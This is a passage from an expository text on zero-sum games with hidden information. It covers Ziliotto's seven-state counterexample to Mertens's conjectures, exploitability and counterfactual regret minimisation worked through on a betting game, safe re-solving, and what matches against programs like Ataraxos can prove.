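In these examples, the limit of the finite values exists but the uniform value does not. Jean-François Mertens conjectured in 1986 that the limit always exists in zero-sum repeated games with finitely many states, actions and signals. He also conjectured that player 1 can guarantee that limit in every long game if player 1 observes everything player 2 observes. Ziliotto (2016), in *Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, disproved both conjectures with a single game.

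The game has seven states. Each player can continue or quit, and only one player's choice matters at a time.

| State | Payoff each round | Who decides | Where quitting leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0⁺⁺ | 0 | player 1 | 0*, for ever |
| 0⁺ | 0 | player 1 | 1⁺⁺ |
| 1⁺⁺ | 1 | player 2 | 1*, for ever |
| 1ᵀ | 1 | player 2 | 1*, for ever |
| 1⁺ | 1 | player 2 | 0⁺⁺ |
| 0* | 0 | nobody | |
| 1* | 1 | nobody | |

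Both players see the payoffs, so they know whether the current state pays 0 or 1, but they cannot tell apart states with the same payoff. Player 1 wants to leave the states that pay 0, but risks getting stuck at 0 forever by quitting too early. Player 2 has the same problem in the states that pay 1, where the risk is getting stuck at 1.

Each time the deciding player continues, both players see a signal that works like a coin toss. A bad toss returns the state to 0⁺⁺ or 1⁺⁺. Each consecutive good toss halves player 1's risk of quitting, so player 1 can choose a risk of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Because of the extra state 1ᵀ, player 2's risk falls only after every second good toss, so player 2 can choose only 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on.

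A player needs about 2/r rounds to reduce the risk to r. With a discount rate of λ, the player loses about 2λ/r by waiting and r from the risk. The total loss is smallest at r = √(2λ), where it is 2√(2λ). A player who has to take twice or half this risk loses 2.5√(2λ). When play starts from 1⁺⁺, the value is close to player 2's total loss divided by the sum of both players' total losses.

When √(2λ) is 1/64, both players can take exactly the right risk, and the value is close to 2/(2 + 2) = 1/2. When it is 1/128, only player 1 can, and the value is close to 2.5/(2 + 2.5) = 5/9. The next power of two suits both players again. Ziliotto's formula gives:

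| Discount rate | Player 1's risk | Player 2's risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8,192 | 1/64 | 1/64 | 0.508 |
| 1/32,768 | 1/128 | 1/256 | 0.559 |
| 1/131,072 | 1/256 | 1/256 | 0.502 |
| 1/524,288 | 1/512 | 1/1,024 | 0.556 |

The discounted value keeps oscillating between about 1/2 and 5/9 however patient the players become. A solver who divided the discount rate by 16 at each step would see 0.508, then 0.502, and wrongly conclude that the values converge to 1/2. Ziliotto later proved that the values of games with payoffs averaged over a fixed number of rounds converge uniformly over all starting beliefs exactly when the discounted values do, so they do not converge here either.

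Nested information does not prevent this. The players always have the same information, so player 1 observes everything that player 2 observes. The swings come from a hidden state that both players influence, combined with a difference in the risks they can choose.

Ziliotto also gives a version with five states in which player 2 always knows the state and player 1 sees only the actions. In the states that pay 0, player 2 tosses a coin to choose between two actions, which replaces the random signals. The value again fails to converge. This does not contradict Renault's theorem on informed controllers, because the theorem requires that the uninformed player cannot influence the state, and here player 1 can.

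### Where the conjectures hold

Ziliotto (2021) proved both conjectures for absorbing games in *Mertens conjectures in absorbing games with incomplete information*. In these games, the position can change at most once, and each player may start with a private signal about a fixed fact that affects the payoffs. The limit exists even when both players have private signals, and if only player 1 has one, player 1 can guarantee the limit.

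The proof replaces the continuous range of beliefs with a finite grid. After each round, it moves the belief at random to one of the surrounding grid points, with probabilities that keep the average belief unchanged. Errors therefore tend to cancel instead of building up, provided the belief does not move too much in total. Ziliotto shows that some nearly optimal strategies meet this condition.

According to Ziliotto, the conjectures also hold in these classes:

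- stochastic games in which both players see the state;
- repeated games with a fixed state and secrets on both sides;
- recursive games in which only player 1 has a secret. These pay 0 every round until the play reaches a final position.

Stochastic games in which both players see the state always have a uniform value, but some other games that satisfy the conjectures have none. The conjectures concern what player 1 can guarantee, and player 2 may be unable to keep player 1 from getting more. When the state is fixed and each player has private information, the second conjecture does not apply, because neither player is better informed.

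Ziliotto conjectures that both of Mertens's conjectures hold when the state has a part that both players see and a part that may be hidden, and the hidden part never returns to a value it has left. The counterexample does not meet this condition, because every bad toss can send the hidden state back to where it started.

*Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026) adapts the seven-state game to prove that a game can lack a uniform value even if it is weakly ergodic, meaning roughly that the influence of the starting point fades. This result does not settle Ziliotto's new conjecture.

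### Payoffs other than the average

Castellon Koltun and colleagues study tail-measurable payoffs, which depend on the whole infinite play but do not change if the players change their actions in finitely many rounds. The long-run average is one example, while a discounted total is not, because changing the first round can change the total. Tail-measurable payoffs can describe the goals of an investor who cares about how much profits fluctuate, or of a research laboratory that cares whether breakthroughs come often enough.

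When the state is fixed and only player 1 knows it, the maxmin is still cav u for every such payoff, where u is now the value of the endless game in which neither player knows the state.

Player 2's side can fail, however. In their example the players take turns, and each chooses between ℓ and r. The two states have probability 1/2 each, and only player 1 knows which one is true. The payoff is:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
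|---|---|---|
| **Player 2 plays ℓ infinitely often** | −1 | 2 |
| **Only player 1 plays ℓ infinitely often** | −2 | 1 |
| **Neither does** | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability of state 1. Then u(p) is 1 − 3p for p ≤ 1/3, 0 for 1/3 ≤ p ≤ 2/3, and 2 − 3p for p ≥ 2/3. The graph of cav u is a straight line from 1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 2/3, so cav u(1/2) = 1/4. Player 1 can guarantee 1/4 by always playing r in state 1 and, in state 2, tossing a coin to choose between playing ℓ for ever and playing r for ever.

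Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by always playing r, since player 1 then gets 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. No strategy of player 2 does better. Suppose that player 1 knows player 2's strategy and plays r for a long time. Player 1 can then predict almost perfectly whether player 2 will keep playing ℓ forever. Let x be the probability that player 2 will keep playing ℓ forever.

- In state 1, player 1 keeps playing r and gets −x on average.
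- In state 2, player 1 keeps playing r if player 2 will go on playing ℓ, and otherwise switches to ℓ. This gives 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x.

The average over the two states is 1/2 for every x. The maxmin is therefore 1/4 and the minmax is 1/2, so the game has no value.

The gap arises because the game has no payoff for each round, so player 2 has no running average to hold below a ceiling. The condition "infinitely often" lets a vanishing share of the rounds decide the payoff, but the gap stays the same if each player instead has to play ℓ in more than 10% of their turns. Castellon Koltun and colleagues leave open which payoffs guarantee a value.

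### Reporting a game without a value

A solver should report both the maxmin and the minmax, each with the strategy that achieves it. If it reported a single number between them, at least one player could not guarantee that payoff. If the game's length or discount rate is known, the solver can also report the value for that length or rate, provided it states which it used.

| Game | Player 1 can guarantee | Player 2 can hold player 1 to | Limit of the finite or discounted values |
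|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and Zamir's example | −1/4 | 0 | −1/8 |
| Coin seen only by player 2 | 0 | 1/2 | exists, between 0 and 1/2 |
| Ziliotto's seven states, from 1⁺⁺ | at most 1/2 | at least 5/9 | none |
| Castellon Koltun and colleagues' example | 1/4 | 1/2 | not defined |

In the seven-state game, the entries are only bounds on the two numbers. A single strategy for player 1 that works whenever the players are patient enough must work at the discount rates where the value is near 1/2, so it can guarantee at most 1/2. Likewise, a single strategy for player 2 must work at the rates where the value is near 5/9, so it cannot guarantee a payoff below 5/9.

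The maxmin and the minmax are each useful without the other. For stochastic games, Neyman constructs strategies that withstand small changes in the weights on the rounds. These strategies exist for any player who has a uniform maxmin, even if the opponent has no matching guarantee.

A computed gap does not prove that a game has no value, because an unfinished computation also leaves a gap. In a discounted pursuit game, for example, the lower and upper bounds approach each other as the algorithm runs, whereas a gap between a maxmin and a minmax stays the same. To tell the two apart, a solver can refine the grid or run the algorithm longer to see whether the gap shrinks, and then use the four questions to check whether the game must have a value.

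## Large games and how to measure a strategy's weakness

In a finite game, a gap between the two players' computed guarantees means that the computation is unfinished, and in a large game it may never finish. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has just under 10¹⁸ positions. Burch, Johanson and Bowling estimated in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) that computing an optimal strategy for it would take hundreds of terabytes of memory. Researchers therefore look for approximate strategies in such games, and then need to measure how far those strategies are from optimal.

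### Exploitability

The exploitability of a strategy is how much less than the game's value the player gets when the opponent responds as well as possible. A solver computes it by fixing the strategy and finding the opponent's best response. This is much easier than solving the game because only one player still has choices to make.

Take the betting game with a pot of 1 and raise the bet from 1 to 2. Player 1's payoffs are now:

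| | Check | Bet, player 2 folds | Bet, player 2 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Winning hand** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Losing hand** | 0 | 1 | −2 |

When winning and losing hands are equally likely, player 1 should bet every winning hand and bluff with 2/3 of the losing ones, and player 2 should call 1/3 of the time. The value is 5/6. Suppose instead that both players keep the frequencies that are optimal for a bet of 1, so player 1 bluffs with half of the losing hands and player 2 calls half the time.

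Player 1 knows the hand, so they can choose the best response to player 2's calling separately for each hand. With a winning hand, player 1 earns 1 by checking and 2 by betting. With a losing hand, player 1 earns 0 by checking and −0.5 by bluffing. Betting the winning hand and checking the losing one earns 1 on average. The game's value is 5/6, so player 2's exploitability is 1 − 5/6 = 1/6.

Player 2 must give the same reply to every bet, whatever the hand. Folding loses 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.75, and calling loses 1/2 × 3 − 1/4 × 2 = 1. Player 2 therefore folds, player 1 gets 0.75, and player 1's exploitability is 1/12.

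In general, let y_i(j) be the probability that player 2 answers action i with reply j. Then

player 2's exploitability = Σ_k p_k max_i Σ_j y_i(j) G_k(i, j) − value,

player 1's exploitability = value − Σ_i min_j Σ_k p_k x_k(i) G_k(i, j).

With several rounds, the solver finds a best response by working backwards from the last move. If the informed player is responding, this means solving an ordinary one-player problem in each state. If the uninformed player is responding, the solver weights each state in proportion to the state's prior probability times the probability that the informed player's fixed strategy produces the actions seen so far.

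A solver can compute the gap between the two best-response payoffs without knowing the game's value. Here the gap is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Some papers report the whole gap, called NashConv. Others, including *StratFormer* (2026) and *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025), report half of it, which is the average of the two exploitabilities. Figures for the same strategies can therefore differ by a factor of two between papers.

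Rudolph and colleagues computed exact best responses in five games with between 6 and 27 million information sets. An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. Their program uses one player's strategy to calculate what each move is worth to the opponent, then works backwards through the opponent's information sets and picks the best move at each. This takes 30 to 90 seconds for most of the games.

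### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is the most common way to find a strategy with low exploitability. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced it in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Two simulated players play each other repeatedly. For every action at every information set, each player keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the mixture actually used.

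1. Start with equal probabilities for all actions.
2. At each information set, compute what each action would earn against the opponent's current strategy. Weight this by the probability that chance and the opponent lead play there, as if the player had been trying to reach it. This is the action's counterfactual value.
3. Subtract the value of the current mixture. The difference is the action's regret, and the player adds it to the action's total.
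4. In the next iteration, play each action in proportion to its total, counting negative totals as 0. If no total is positive, use equal probabilities.
5. After T iterations, output the average of the strategies. At each information set, weight an iteration's mixture by the probability that the player's own earlier moves led there.

Step 4 is Blackwell's method from the uninformed player's defence, with regrets in place of losses and every ceiling set to 0.

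The output has to be each player's average strategy because the regrets determine how far the averages are from optimal. Against the average of player 2's strategies, any fixed strategy of player 1 earns what it would have earned on average over the T iterations. The best fixed strategy therefore earns player 1's actual average payoff plus player 1's average regret. The same holds for player 2, and the actual payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum. So the gap between the two best-response payoffs, both measured as payoffs to player 1, is the sum of the two players' average regrets.

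Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's average regret is at most

D × N × √A / √T,

where D is the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs, N is the number of the player's information sets and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving the bound takes four times as many iterations.

### The first iterations by hand

In the betting game with a bet of 2, player 1 has one information set for each hand, and player 2 has a single information set, reached after a bet. Both players start by choosing each action with probability 1/2. With a losing hand, bluffing earns 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 2 = −0.5, checking earns 0 and the mixture earns −0.25, so the regrets are −0.25 for bluffing and 0.25 for checking. Chance deals a losing hand half the time, so player 1 adds half of each regret, −0.125 and 0.125, to the totals. With a winning hand, player 1 adds 0.25 for betting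 and −0.25 for checking.

Player 2 loses 0.5 by folding, because player 1 bets half the time and each fold loses 1. Calling loses 1/2 × (1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 2) = 0.25, and an even mixture of the two loses 0.375. Relative to the mixture, calling therefore has a regret of 0.125 and folding has a regret of −0.125. In the second iteration, player 1 bets every winning hand and never bluffs, and player 2 always calls.

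| Iteration | Bluff | Call | Total for bluffing | Total for checking a losing hand | Total for calling | Total for folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.813 | 0.125 | −0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.313 | 0.125 | −1.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.125 | −2.75 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.388 | −0.175 | −2.85 | 1 |

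The "Bluff" and "Call" columns give the probabilities used in that iteration, and the totals are those at its end. From iteration 7 player 1 bluffs every time. Player 2 still folds every time until iteration 13, because the total for calling first has to climb back above 0. By iteration 18 player 2 calls every bet. The strategies swing from one extreme to the other while their averages approach the solution:

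| Iterations | Average bluff | Average call | Player 1 guarantees | Player 2 holds player 1 to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Solution | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |

The totals give the same gaps. After five iterations the largest totals at the three information sets are 0.25, 0.188 and 1, and their sum divided by 5 is 0.29.

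A common mistake is to use the last iteration's strategies instead of the averages. After iteration 12, the last strategies are to always bluff and always fold, which gives a gap of 0.5, no better than at the start. With this mistake, exploitability keeps jumping up and down instead of shrinking.

The theoretical bound is very loose here. By this bound, the gap after T iterations is at most 21.2/√T, which is 4.7 after 20 iterations, and guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 would take 4.5 million iterations.

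CFR+, a variant described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), resets every negative total to 0 after each iteration. In this game, that shortens player 2's long wait before calling again, from iteration 13 to iteration 5, and player 1 starts bluffing in iteration 4 instead of 6. Discounted CFR, in its usual setting, halves the negative totals each time and also shrinks the positive ones slightly.

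Rudolph and colleagues ran these methods for 512 iterations on small board games in which each player's moves are hidden from the other. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn. A win is worth 1. The table also includes fictitious play, an older method in which each player repeatedly plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies.

| Exploitability after 512 iterations | CFR | CFR+ | Discounted CFR | Fictitious play |
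|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.0108 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.102 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.0162 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.287 |
| Abrupt dark hex, 3 × 3 | 0.0296 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 | 0.193 |

### Why the rest of a game cannot be solved on its own

All these methods store numbers for every information set in the game. A chess program can avoid this by looking only at the current position and what may follow. In a game with hidden information, that approach can fail badly, even if both players have played perfectly so far.

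The betting game with a bet of 1 shows this. Player 1 should bluff with half the losing hands, and player 2 should call half the time. After a bet, player 2 believes that player 1 has a winning hand with probability 2/3, so folding and calling lose the same amount on average. A solver that fixes this belief and solves only the rest of the game finds that every reply is optimal, and may return "always fold". Player 1 can then bluff with every losing hand and win 1 on average instead of 0.75. "Always call" also lets player 1 win 1 on average, by never bluffing and winning 2 with every winning hand. The belief of 2/3 is correct only if player 1 bluffs with half the losing hands, and neither reply gives player 1 a reason to do that.

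Researchers call this unsafe re-solving. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that it has no guarantee even when the solver derives the belief from optimal play in the whole game, and that in practice it can produce highly exploitable strategies.

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, give an example in which the right reply depends on a branch of the game that was not reached. Player 1 sees a fair coin land, then either sells it, for 0.5 if it shows heads and −0.5 if it shows tails, or plays on and lets player 2 guess. Player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time. If the two selling prices are swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the game after player 1 plays on is the same.

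### The repair

Burch and colleagues found the first safe method. Before discarding the old strategy for the rest of the game, the solver records the most the opponent could get there with each possible hand. These amounts are ceilings, like the w_k in the one-round linear program. If the new strategy keeps every hand at or below its ceiling, the whole strategy is no more exploitable than before.

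To find one, the solver lets the opponent choose, at the start of the remaining game, whether to take the amount recorded for their hand and stop, or play on. Each hand's starting probability comes from chance and the re-solving player's earlier play, leaving out the opponent's own choices.

In the betting game, the recorded amounts are 1.5 for a winning hand and 0 for a losing one, and each hand has probability 1/2. If player 2 always folds, player 1 plays on with a losing hand and gets 1, but takes the recorded 1.5 with a winning hand. If player 2 calls with probability c, player 1 can get 1 + c with a winning hand and 1 − 2c with a losing one. Keeping the winning hand's payoff at or below 1.5 requires c ≤ 1/2, and keeping the losing hand's payoff at or below 0 requires c ≥ 1/2, so player 2's only safe strategy is to call half the time.

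With nested information and public actions, only the uninformed player needs this repair. The informed player's opponent has no private hand, so there is only one ceiling when the informed player re-solves, and any optimal solution at the current belief stays within it.

The method protects a strategy but may not improve it. In the coin game, suppose the old strategy guesses heads 1/2 of the time, guesses tails 1/4 of the time and forfeits 1/4 of the time, where a forfeit gives player 1 a payoff of 1, as a wrong guess does. Player 1 can then get 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails by playing on. With these values as ceilings, player 2 must guess heads at least half the time, which rules out the optimal 25%. But player 1 would never play on with heads for less than the selling price of 0.5, so Brown and Sandholm raise the ceiling for heads to 0.5, which allows the optimal strategy. If the solver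 will re-solve several branches separately, it has to divide any such increase among them, or the opponent could gain it more than once.

Researchers measured exploitability on a simplified two-player hold'em game with one round of shared cards. The starting strategy came from a smaller game that treats similar hands as identical. Exploitability is given in thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand.

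| | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Starting strategy | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Safe re-solving | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Best of their variants | 37.2 | 8.8 |

Unsafe re-solving did better than plain safe re-solving in most of the tests, but in the game with the finer starting strategy, it made that strategy almost ten times worse. The variant in the last row uses estimates of what each hand would get under optimal play and divides the allowances aggressively, giving up part of the guarantee to get these results. Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, relied on re-solving of this kind.

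### Searching with public beliefs

Re-solving makes search possible. A program looks a few moves ahead from the current public position, re-solves that part of the game, makes a move and repeats. At the edge of the search, it needs to estimate the value of the rest of the game as a function of the players' beliefs. Under nested information that function is V(p), and a belief over the states is enough, but in poker the program has to keep probabilities for both players' possible hands, 1,326 each in Texas hold'em.

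Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that such methods need more computation as the number of hidden possibilities grows. Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has over 10³³ possible arrangements. Their program, Ataraxos, considers only a sample of them. One neural network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and another plays out each candidate move from the sampled positions. The program then shifts its move probabilities a limited amount towards the moves that did well. It searched 40 moves ahead with 1,000 playouts, taking about 1.3 seconds per move.

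The sampled pieces are the ones Ataraxos itself would probably have in that position. They may be wrong if the opponent plays differently, which is the same weakness that makes belief-tracking unsafe for an uninformed player. Keeping the shift small reduces the loss but does not put an upper limit on it.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Exact exploitability figures exist for small and medium games. *StratFormer* reports that a million iterations of CFR brought exploitability below 10⁻⁶ in a small poker game with 936 information sets. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) tests a search that learns its own simplified model of the game and measures its exploitability only in smaller games. Limit hold'em remains the largest commonly played poker game in which a strategy's exploitability has been measured near zero. In 2015 the program Cepheus used CFR+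 on the whole game to bring exploitability below a thousandth of a big blind per game.

Neural networks trained by self-play can handle larger games but are less exact. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven such methods over 7,000 training runs. Three general-purpose methods that improve a strategy by small, regularised steps did at least as well as those built on CFR, fictitious play or repeated best responses. One of the three, MMD, reached an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex. Discounted CFR, which stores every information set, got below 0.002 in both. The ranking may not hold in other games, since Ghimire and colleagues found two of the general methods less accurate than a more specialised one on their motion game.

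For the largest games, the evidence of a strategy's strength comes from matches. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws, after training that cost a few thousand dollars. It also won all four of its 50-game series against leading players of Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces a side. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that beat the two strongest human players of that real-time strategy game 189–67 and 32–18.

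### What a match can prove

In the betting game with a bet of 2, a player 1 who never bluffs averages 1.5 against an opponent who always calls, while the optimal strategy averages only 0.83. A tournament full of callers would therefore rank never bluffing above the optimal strategy, but an opponent who folds to every bet holds a player who never bluffs to 0.5. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that tests against fixed opponents can hide a strategy's weakness, and computes exact best responses instead.

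A win is therefore evidence about the loser's exploitability, not the winner's. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, Ataraxos averaged 0.7 a game against Niemeijer. If the players' sides balance out, so that the value is 0, his play in that match was exploitable by at least about 0.7 a game, allowing for luck, since a best response might have won more. The result puts no limit on what another opponent could win from Ataraxos. The match was a harder test than most, because Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in a program that did not adapt to him, but 20 games give one person little time to find a best response.

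DeepMind (2022) made a stronger claim about DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program, describing it as very hard to exploit and citing its top-three ranking on an online platform. The ranking is good evidence that DeepNash plays well against the people on that platform. Sokota and colleagues report that the best humans remained ahead of DeepNash.

Luck also hides small differences in skill. Zinkevich and colleagues calculate that a poker player who is better by 0.01 small bets per hand would need to play over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead. Testing a strategy in a simplified game can also understate its weakness. Their strategy could lose only about 0.002 small bets per hand in the simplified game they solved, but it could lose more in real poker, where opponents can use distinctions between hands that the simplified game leaves out.

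When an exact best response is out of reach, a solver can train an opponent to beat the fixed strategy. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) does this with search and reinforcement learning, and its trained opponent learned to exploit an AlphaZero-style agent. The opponent's average winnings above the game's value, after allowing for luck, are a lower bound on the strategy's exploitability. If the opponent wins no more than the value, the strategy may be sound or the training may have been too weak. Running the same training against a strategy with a known flaw helps to tell which.
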